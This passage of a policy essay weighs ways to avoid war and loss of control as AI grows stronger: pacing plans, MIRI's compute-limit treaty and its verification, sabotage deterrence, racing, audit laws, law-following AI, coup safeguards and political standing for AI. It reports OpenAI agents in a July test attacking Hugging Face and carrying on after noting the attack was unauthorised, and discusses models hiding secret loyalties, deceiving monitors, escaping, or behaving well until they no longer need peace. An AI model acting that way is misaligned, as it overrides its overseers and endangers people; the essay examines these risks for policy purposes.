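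Without such an arrangement, a company that slows down may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, and events since September fit that description fairly well. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the dispute. Elon Musk endorsed pacing but said companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding a model reduces misuse, but it would do little to reassure a foreign government, which would worry about what the company had and might find it harder to learn what that was.

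Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-like access, but Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received all of it, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. A government would presumably guard its military secrets even more closely.

China is the hardest problem for Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length, two waits would use up a six-month lead unless China slowed down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says Amodei would protect the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. This may give the US more time, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that pacing is a way to keep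 them in second place. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times has already called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. A country that expected to remain behind permanently would have a classic motive for preventive war.

### A treaty that halts the path to superintelligence

MIRI would stop the growth of AI power much earlier. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would let people keep using today's AI but ban training much stronger systems until it was safe to do so.

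The draft forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and puts runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> under supervision. It also limits further training of an existing model to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the 10<sup>24</sup> limit is about a twentieth of that.

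Anyone who owned AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, would have to keep their chips at registered sites that inspectors could monitor. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They could reach 10<sup>22</sup> in about 18 days, so an unregistered owner could still train small models.

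MIRI's proposed treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. Members could respond to a serious breach with sanctions and eventually with cyberattacks or military force, including against countries that had not joined.

The treaty would probably reduce the danger of war between its two leading members, because neither would have to fear that the other was about to build a decisive weapon. But a nuclear-armed country might refuse to join, and members would then have to choose between attacking it and letting it continue. They might also attack a country over a secret AI project that didn't exist. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, although inspectors were in the country until shortly before the invasion. It might be at least as hard to prove that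 a country has no secret AI project.

The gap between the treaty's cap and superintelligence also matters. Suppose a country that cheated would need two years to get from the permitted level to a decisive advantage, and other countries would need six months to discover the project. They would then have 18 months for sanctions and negotiation. If the permitted level were only three months from a decisive advantage, they would find out too late, or feel they had to attack on weak evidence. A lower cap gives up more of the benefits of AI but makes a hasty war less likely.

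### Whether a halt could be checked

Rendall and colleagues consider it a key question whether anyone could verify such an agreement and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. Arms control history gives some reason for doubt. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

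Large-scale AI training is harder to hide than a laboratory. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would occupy nearly 300,000 H100s for 100 days and use roughly 400 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and a power supply that large is also hard to hide. Chip supply is concentrated too, since chipmakers rely on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors could therefore track most new chips from the factory.

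MIRI's limit is harder to verify because it is so low. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need only about 300 H100s for 100 days, and those chips could fit in an ordinary building. Inspectors could not expect to find such a building from the air, so they would have to know where nearly all the chips were, including those that companies bought before the treaty and those that smugglers had moved.

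Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would later collect the fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the owner for matching training records. They could then re-run parts of the training to check that the records were genuine. If a secret run used 1% of the registered chips, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run. The method would miss unregistered chips, and it depends on hardware that a government could not tamper with even if it had the chips in its possession.

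A more basic objection is that training keeps getting more efficient. Rendall and colleagues think that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Suppose that superintelligence would take 10<sup>27</sup> operations with today's methods, and that this requirement falls by two-thirds every year. The requirement would drop below MIRI's limit in a little over six years. If a ban on research slowed the decline to a halving every two years, the drop would take about 20 years.

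These figures are invented, but they illustrate why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. Research is harder to police, since a good idea can fit on one page and many people would object to a government deciding what mathematicians may publish. The best reply is that testing ideas about AI also takes a lot of computing, so limits on chips would slow the research too. A temporary treaty could then gain many years, and developers might solve alignment in that time.

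A government might still cheat if it expected to gain enough. Suppose it values keeping the treaty at 40, a successful secret project at 100 and getting caught at −50. It would cheat only if it thought the chance of getting caught was below 40%. If it valued success at 1,000 because it believed superintelligence would let it dominate the world, it would cheat unless that chance was above 91%. But suppose it also thought the project had an even chance of producing a system that escaped control, and valued that outcome at −1,000. The project would then be worth nothing on average even if nobody discovered it, so the government would do better to keep the treaty. A treaty may therefore depend as much on what governments believe about alignment as on the quality of inspections.

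### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed an arrangement that would need no treaty. It is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively tried to dominate the others through AI, a rival would sabotage its project. The rival could start by spying and quietly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Each state would know this and so would not make the attempt.

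They argue that the leading powers are already close to this situation, since each can damage the other's projects. They want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also hope the threat will push states towards inspections that both sides can trust.

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of MIRI doubted that the proposal met the normal conditions for deterrence, which are that a state knows which act will bring an attack and that its rival can see that act in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were particularly worried about AI that rapidly improves itself, but that is difficult to observe from outside and may come too late to stop. Self-improvement is also a matter of degree. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with the help of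 AI, and it is not obvious whether this should be enough to trigger an attack.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney stress how different mutual sabotage is from nuclear deterrence. A government can see a missile launch and knows roughly what its own missiles would do in return. But it may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence, and it can't be sure that an attack would do more than delay the project.

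In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object to comparing this scheme with mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on states threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas this scheme relies on them threatening to attack first to stop a rival's research. A state that expected such an attack would have good reason to hide and scatter its data centres, making its rivals less certain of what it was doing. It might also strike first at the forces that could sabotage it.

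Past sabotage partly supports the critics. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and people into a secret nuclear programme. But the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's programme somewhat without starting a war. Neither country had nuclear weapons. The evidence suggests that covert sabotage can gain some time at a tolerable risk, but it doesn't show that sabotage can keep the United States and China from building superintelligence.

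Sabotage might work better with clearer and earlier limits, and with inspectors to establish who had crossed them. But the more of these measures a government added, the more its policy would resemble MIRI's treaty, which also ultimately relies on the threat of force. The remaining difference is that under a treaty, both sides would already have agreed on what counts as a violation.

### The case for racing

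Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the safest course for the United States was to stay well ahead of China. With a two-year lead, for instance, it could spend six months on alignment at the critical moment and still finish first, which a two-month lead would not allow. It could then set the terms of an international safety regime from a strong position. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall.

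Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner would use an American lead to make AI safer. But his plan depends on China standing by while the United States builds a system that could disarm it. Rendall and colleagues think this could be hard to achieve, and they add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. The plan also depends on Washington choosing to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

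In *Against Racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in any country's interest. Racing would leave less time for alignment research, encourage secrecy, and make nuclear relations less stable. Winning may also be worth less than supporters of racing think, because a lead might not let the winner dominate everyone else, and rivals might soon catch up through spying. They think that cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the benefits at much lower risk.

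The first two points make the strongest case against racing when taken together. If superintelligence is powerful enough to decide the contest between states, then losing control of it, or provoking a war by approaching it, would be extremely dangerous. If it is not that powerful, coming second is tolerable. The third point is weaker because cooperation may not be available. A country that can't get an agreement has to compare racing with slowing down alone, which might let a much more reckless rival build the first superintelligence.

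A race can be more dangerous than its participants want. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It also rises when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. This is a problem for proposals that rely on openness, because publishing each country's progress without limiting it could make the race more dangerous. Countries that agree to measure progress should probably also agree on what to do with the results.

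In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a reckless race but also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the benefits of AI, his view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, since the worry about authoritarian states would no longer apply. Zvi also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely.

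### Where matters stood in early December 2026

The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" when Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in September. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). American and Chinese teams had already discussed AI during their trade talks (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

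Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November that the two countries had established the dialogue. They would exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Such a channel could prevent a war even if nobody slowed AI development. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese power stations, the US government would need to quickly convince China that it had not ordered the attack.

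Bessent also said the two sides would advance the dialogue at the November summit in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal meeting. Nothing the two governments have described would limit how fast either develops AI. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them, so that the tools would exist if the politics changed.

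The US government currently opposes a slowdown. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that people have to watch it carefully. Some members of Congress do want a slowdown, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the White House may well resist any bill they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

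The companies have slowed parts of their work without stopping. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training. The company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, though that doesn't prove all training has resumed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, and by the end of the month had paused general releases of new frontier models. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If he isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, Anthropic will wait longer.

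## Laws and institutions for a society that contains powerful AI

Slowing AI down only gains time, which a government could use to change its laws. Proposed changes address different causes of violence. Better testing could prevent wars that start because one side misjudges the other. Other measures would make AI systems refuse criminal orders, stop a small group from using obedient machines to seize a country, or give AI systems a peaceful way to press their claims.

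### Measuring what AI systems can do

In Fearon's theory, disagreement about who would win a war can rule out a peaceful deal. Independent tests could narrow that disagreement. They could also show a government that a system was becoming dangerous while people could still switch it off. Illinois, the European Union and the White House all took steps towards outside checks in 2026.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | White House accord |
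|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | An outside firm that the developer hires | The European Commission's AI Office | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company works with |
| What is binding | Publishing a safety plan, following it and having a yearly audit | Documenting models and reducing the risk of large-scale harm | Nothing |
| Highest fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
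| From when | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

The EU has by far the strongest powers. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order the company to fix problems, and the risks it covers include loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the highest EU fine would be $1.2 billion. After the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

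The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, some of them about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU AI Act mainly covers models offered in Europe, so it may not apply to a model that an American company uses only internally.

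Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). However, the auditors will check whether a company complies with its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company that promised little could pass easily.

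The bill's reporting rules also leave gaps. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to report a loss of control within 72 hours, but only if someone dies or is hurt. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. The Senate's version does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which would help with systems the public never sees.

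An auditor may also go easy on the company that pays it. The Senate's version forbids a developer to make payment depend on the result, but a company could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. A 2013 study by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan suggests how to reduce this problem. For some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, the researchers assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Random assignment might work for AI too, though it needs a pool of competent auditors, and few outside firms have experience with frontier models.

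The White House accord has no legal force, although Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". In the one-page document, six companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method.

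Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would have stopped states from imposing new audit requirements on AI developers. One of its sponsors now proposes to preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The technology industry wants one national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects even to a three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

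Even thorough audits would solve only half of the problem that Fearon describes, because people would learn about AI systems but an AI system would not learn how well people could fight back. A system that overestimated its chances might still attack. People could correct its mistake by showing that their defences worked, for instance by regularly cutting off data centres in drills, but the system might also learn from the drills what it had to get around.

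### AI that refuses illegal orders

A boss who tells an accountant to hide money has to worry that the accountant will refuse or go to the police. An AI agent might simply obey. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter call such agents "AI henchmen". They want developers to build agents that refuse orders to break core parts of criminal or constitutional law, at least in government and other high-stakes settings.

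Earlier scholars imagined translating laws into computer code, which is very hard for words such as "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues think this translation is no longer necessary because language models can read a law and reason about how it applies. The AI agents would have legal duties but would not need rights.

These duties would not depend on punishment, which Salib and Goldstein think would hardly deter a system that already expects deletion. A law-following agent would refuse to break the law because its developers had trained it to, so the proposal can work only as well as alignment does. Training might produce an agent that obeys the law only when it thinks someone is watching. In July, some of OpenAI's agents noted that their attack was probably unauthorised and carried on. Still, the law may be an easier target for training than human values in general, because legislatures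 have written it down and courts have applied it to a huge number of cases.

However, the law is often unclear. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. American appeals courts disagreed for years about whether such misuse was a federal computer crime, so an AI agent asked to do something similar in 2020 could not have looked up the answer. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided, by six votes to three, that it was not a federal computer crime.

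A sensible compromise would be to require AI agents to be more certain that an action is legal when it could do more harm. An agent might go ahead with an unusual tax arrangement if it was probably legal, but refuse to disable a power station if there was even a 1% chance that this was a crime. If agents refused everything that a court might conceivably forbid, they would turn down a lot of honest work and users would switch to less scrupulous ones, but if they accepted any reading of the law that a lawyer could defend, a clever owner could talk them into almost anything.

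Unjust laws are a harder problem. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Deputies voted under intimidation, and many of the government's opponents were already in prison or in hiding. An AI system that followed the law as published would probably still have served the regime. Human officials can soften a bad law by ignoring it or working slowly.

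An agent that only refuses to break the law would not have to enforce it or report people who broke it. Developers could also let it refuse orders that were legal but monstrous. But each exception would give the agent more room to act on its own values, and the proposal is attractive largely because people would not have to trust those values. Law-following AI would also do little to prevent wars between countries, since each army's machines would follow their own government's law.

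### Keeping force in many hands

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its members refused, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this protection against coups. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers to fight and officials to run the state, but it no longer matters whether people refuse if machines can do that work.

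A plot would also be easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a coup has a 2% chance of exposing it. A plot with 50 members would then have about a 36% chance of staying secret, and a plot with five members about 90%.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could gain this power. First, a president or chief executive might have AI systems built to be loyal to them personally. Second, somebody inside an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty that showed only at the decisive moment. The models could pass this loyalty on to their successors, which they increasingly help build. Third, a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. The group would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

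Though not an AI takeover, such a coup could start a civil war, and a foreign government that saw one coming might attack first.

Forethought's report proposes that companies write rules against helping with coups into the instructions that govern their models, and that auditors check the models for secret loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one company's hidden instructions could not control the whole army, and that several groups share the strongest capabilities rather than leaving them to one. A legislature with good AI of its own could more easily see what a president was doing.

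Some of these safeguards conflict with other kinds of safety. The more people who can use a very capable system, the more likely someone is to steal or misuse it. A single national project would be easier to inspect and slow down than five competing ones, but it would also be more useful to anyone planning a coup.

Somebody must also be able to correct a military AI that misreads the law. If only the president can retrain it, it offers no protection against the president, and if nobody can, people have lost control of their army. A government could require two of three officials from different branches to approve every change. If each official had a 10% chance of going along with a coup, and they decided independently, at least two would go along with it about 3% of the time. A president who chose all three officials could easily make that outcome far more likely.

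The simplest safeguard is to keep enough human soldiers to stop the machines. It would also weaken a country the most if a rival had automated its army and could fight much faster. Governments might need to agree to limit military automation before any of them felt able to keep those soldiers.

### Political standing for AI systems

A group with no lawful way to change the rules may turn to violence. Goldstein fears that people will treat AI systems like a subordinated ethnic group, and that the systems will respond by starting a civil war, most likely in a weak state. He suggests giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, making them citizens of existing countries, or founding a democratic AI state.

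Antarctica would provide a clear border. It has no permanent population to displace, and its cold would help with cooling. But it has very little electricity or industry, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and new territorial claims. A more basic problem is that a border makes peace easier only if each side keeps most of what it values on its own side, and the systems' customers, chip factories and copies would mostly be elsewhere.

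Goldstein hopes that citizenship would divide AI systems along national lines, because a system with legal and political rights in a country would identify with that country instead of with an AI government. This might make AI systems less likely to unite against people. It might also make wars between countries worse, because each government would have loyal AI systems on its side.

The idea of a democratic AI state relies on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never go to war with one another. The usual explanations for this finding may not apply to AI. Human voters have reason to remove a leader who starts a war, since they might have to fight in it or pay for it, but an AI voter with backup copies would risk much less. An AI state would also have no democratic history, and Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries becoming democracies were unusually likely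 to fight, though other scholars dispute this.

The most serious objection to all three proposals is that they would give power to systems whose goals nobody knows. A misaligned system would have good reason to ask for a vote or a territory, and would probably behave well until it got one. Companies are a weak precedent because they can own property and sue but do not vote or govern territory. Goldstein wants institutions that would give AI systems a reason to cooperate whatever their goals were. That may work while peace benefits both sides, but a system could use its position to reach a point where it no longer needed peace.

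If every AI agent had a vote, a company could also change the result of an election by running more copies. Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by fewer than 30,000 votes, and OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in the July test alone. About 25 times that number of agents could have changed the Wisconsin result. Making copies share a vote, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, would help, but officials would still have to decide how different two systems must be to count as two voters. A legislature could instead reserve a fixed number of seats for AI systems, much as New Zealand has had seats for Māori voters since 1867. Running more copies would then not add seats, although it might affect which AI systems filled them.

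### AI legal personality today

Lawmakers have mostly moved in the opposite direction. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. The Idaho and Utah laws also cover animals and parts of nature, which some campaigners want courts to treat as persons. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and forbid them to marry or own property. American appeals courts have held that an AI system cannot be the inventor on a patent or the author of a copyrighted work.

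In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia in 2017, mainly as a publicity event.

An AI system might get some of the same powers through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that in parts of the United States, someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow an AI system's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. The company could own property and go to court because it is a legal person. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this arrangement. If courts did accept it, a state law that only denied personhood to AI might not prevent it.

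Bans on AI personhood would block the kind of contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have. They would still allow law-following AI, because O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Such bans are a weak protection for people because a legislature can repeal them.

### Which measures have to come first

Audit laws work only while companies have to obey courts and AI systems stay where companies put them. The EU could order a company to withdraw a model, but the order would not remove a copy that had escaped to undiscovered computers. Mandatory kill switches, proposals for which have support in both American parties according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), have the same limit. These measures depend on people being more powerful than the AI systems,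 so they would have to reveal a danger while people could still act on it.

If an AI system could be trained to follow the law, it might continue to do so after becoming stronger than people. But developers would have to train this behavior and check that it was real while they could still correct the system. They would also need to decide by then who could change the law, since a system that obeyed every new statute would serve whoever controlled the legislature. Similarly, legislators can demand safeguards against coups while the army still consists mostly of people, but they may be unable to enforce that demand once the army is automated.

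Granting AI systems political standing early would show goodwill, and people could still withdraw it if the systems abused it, but people would know less about what the systems wanted. If people waited too long, they might have little choice but to grant it. A cautious government could start with something easy to reverse, such as letting a human trustee bring an AI system's complaints to a regulator. It could hold off on granting votes or territory until developers had a reliable way to examine a system's goals. That order protects people better, but AI systems would have to wait for powers they may soon be able to take without permission.

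Illinois's audit requirement takes effect about ten months after the date by which Ajeya Cotra expects AI agents to be able to hide copies of themselves inside an AI company.
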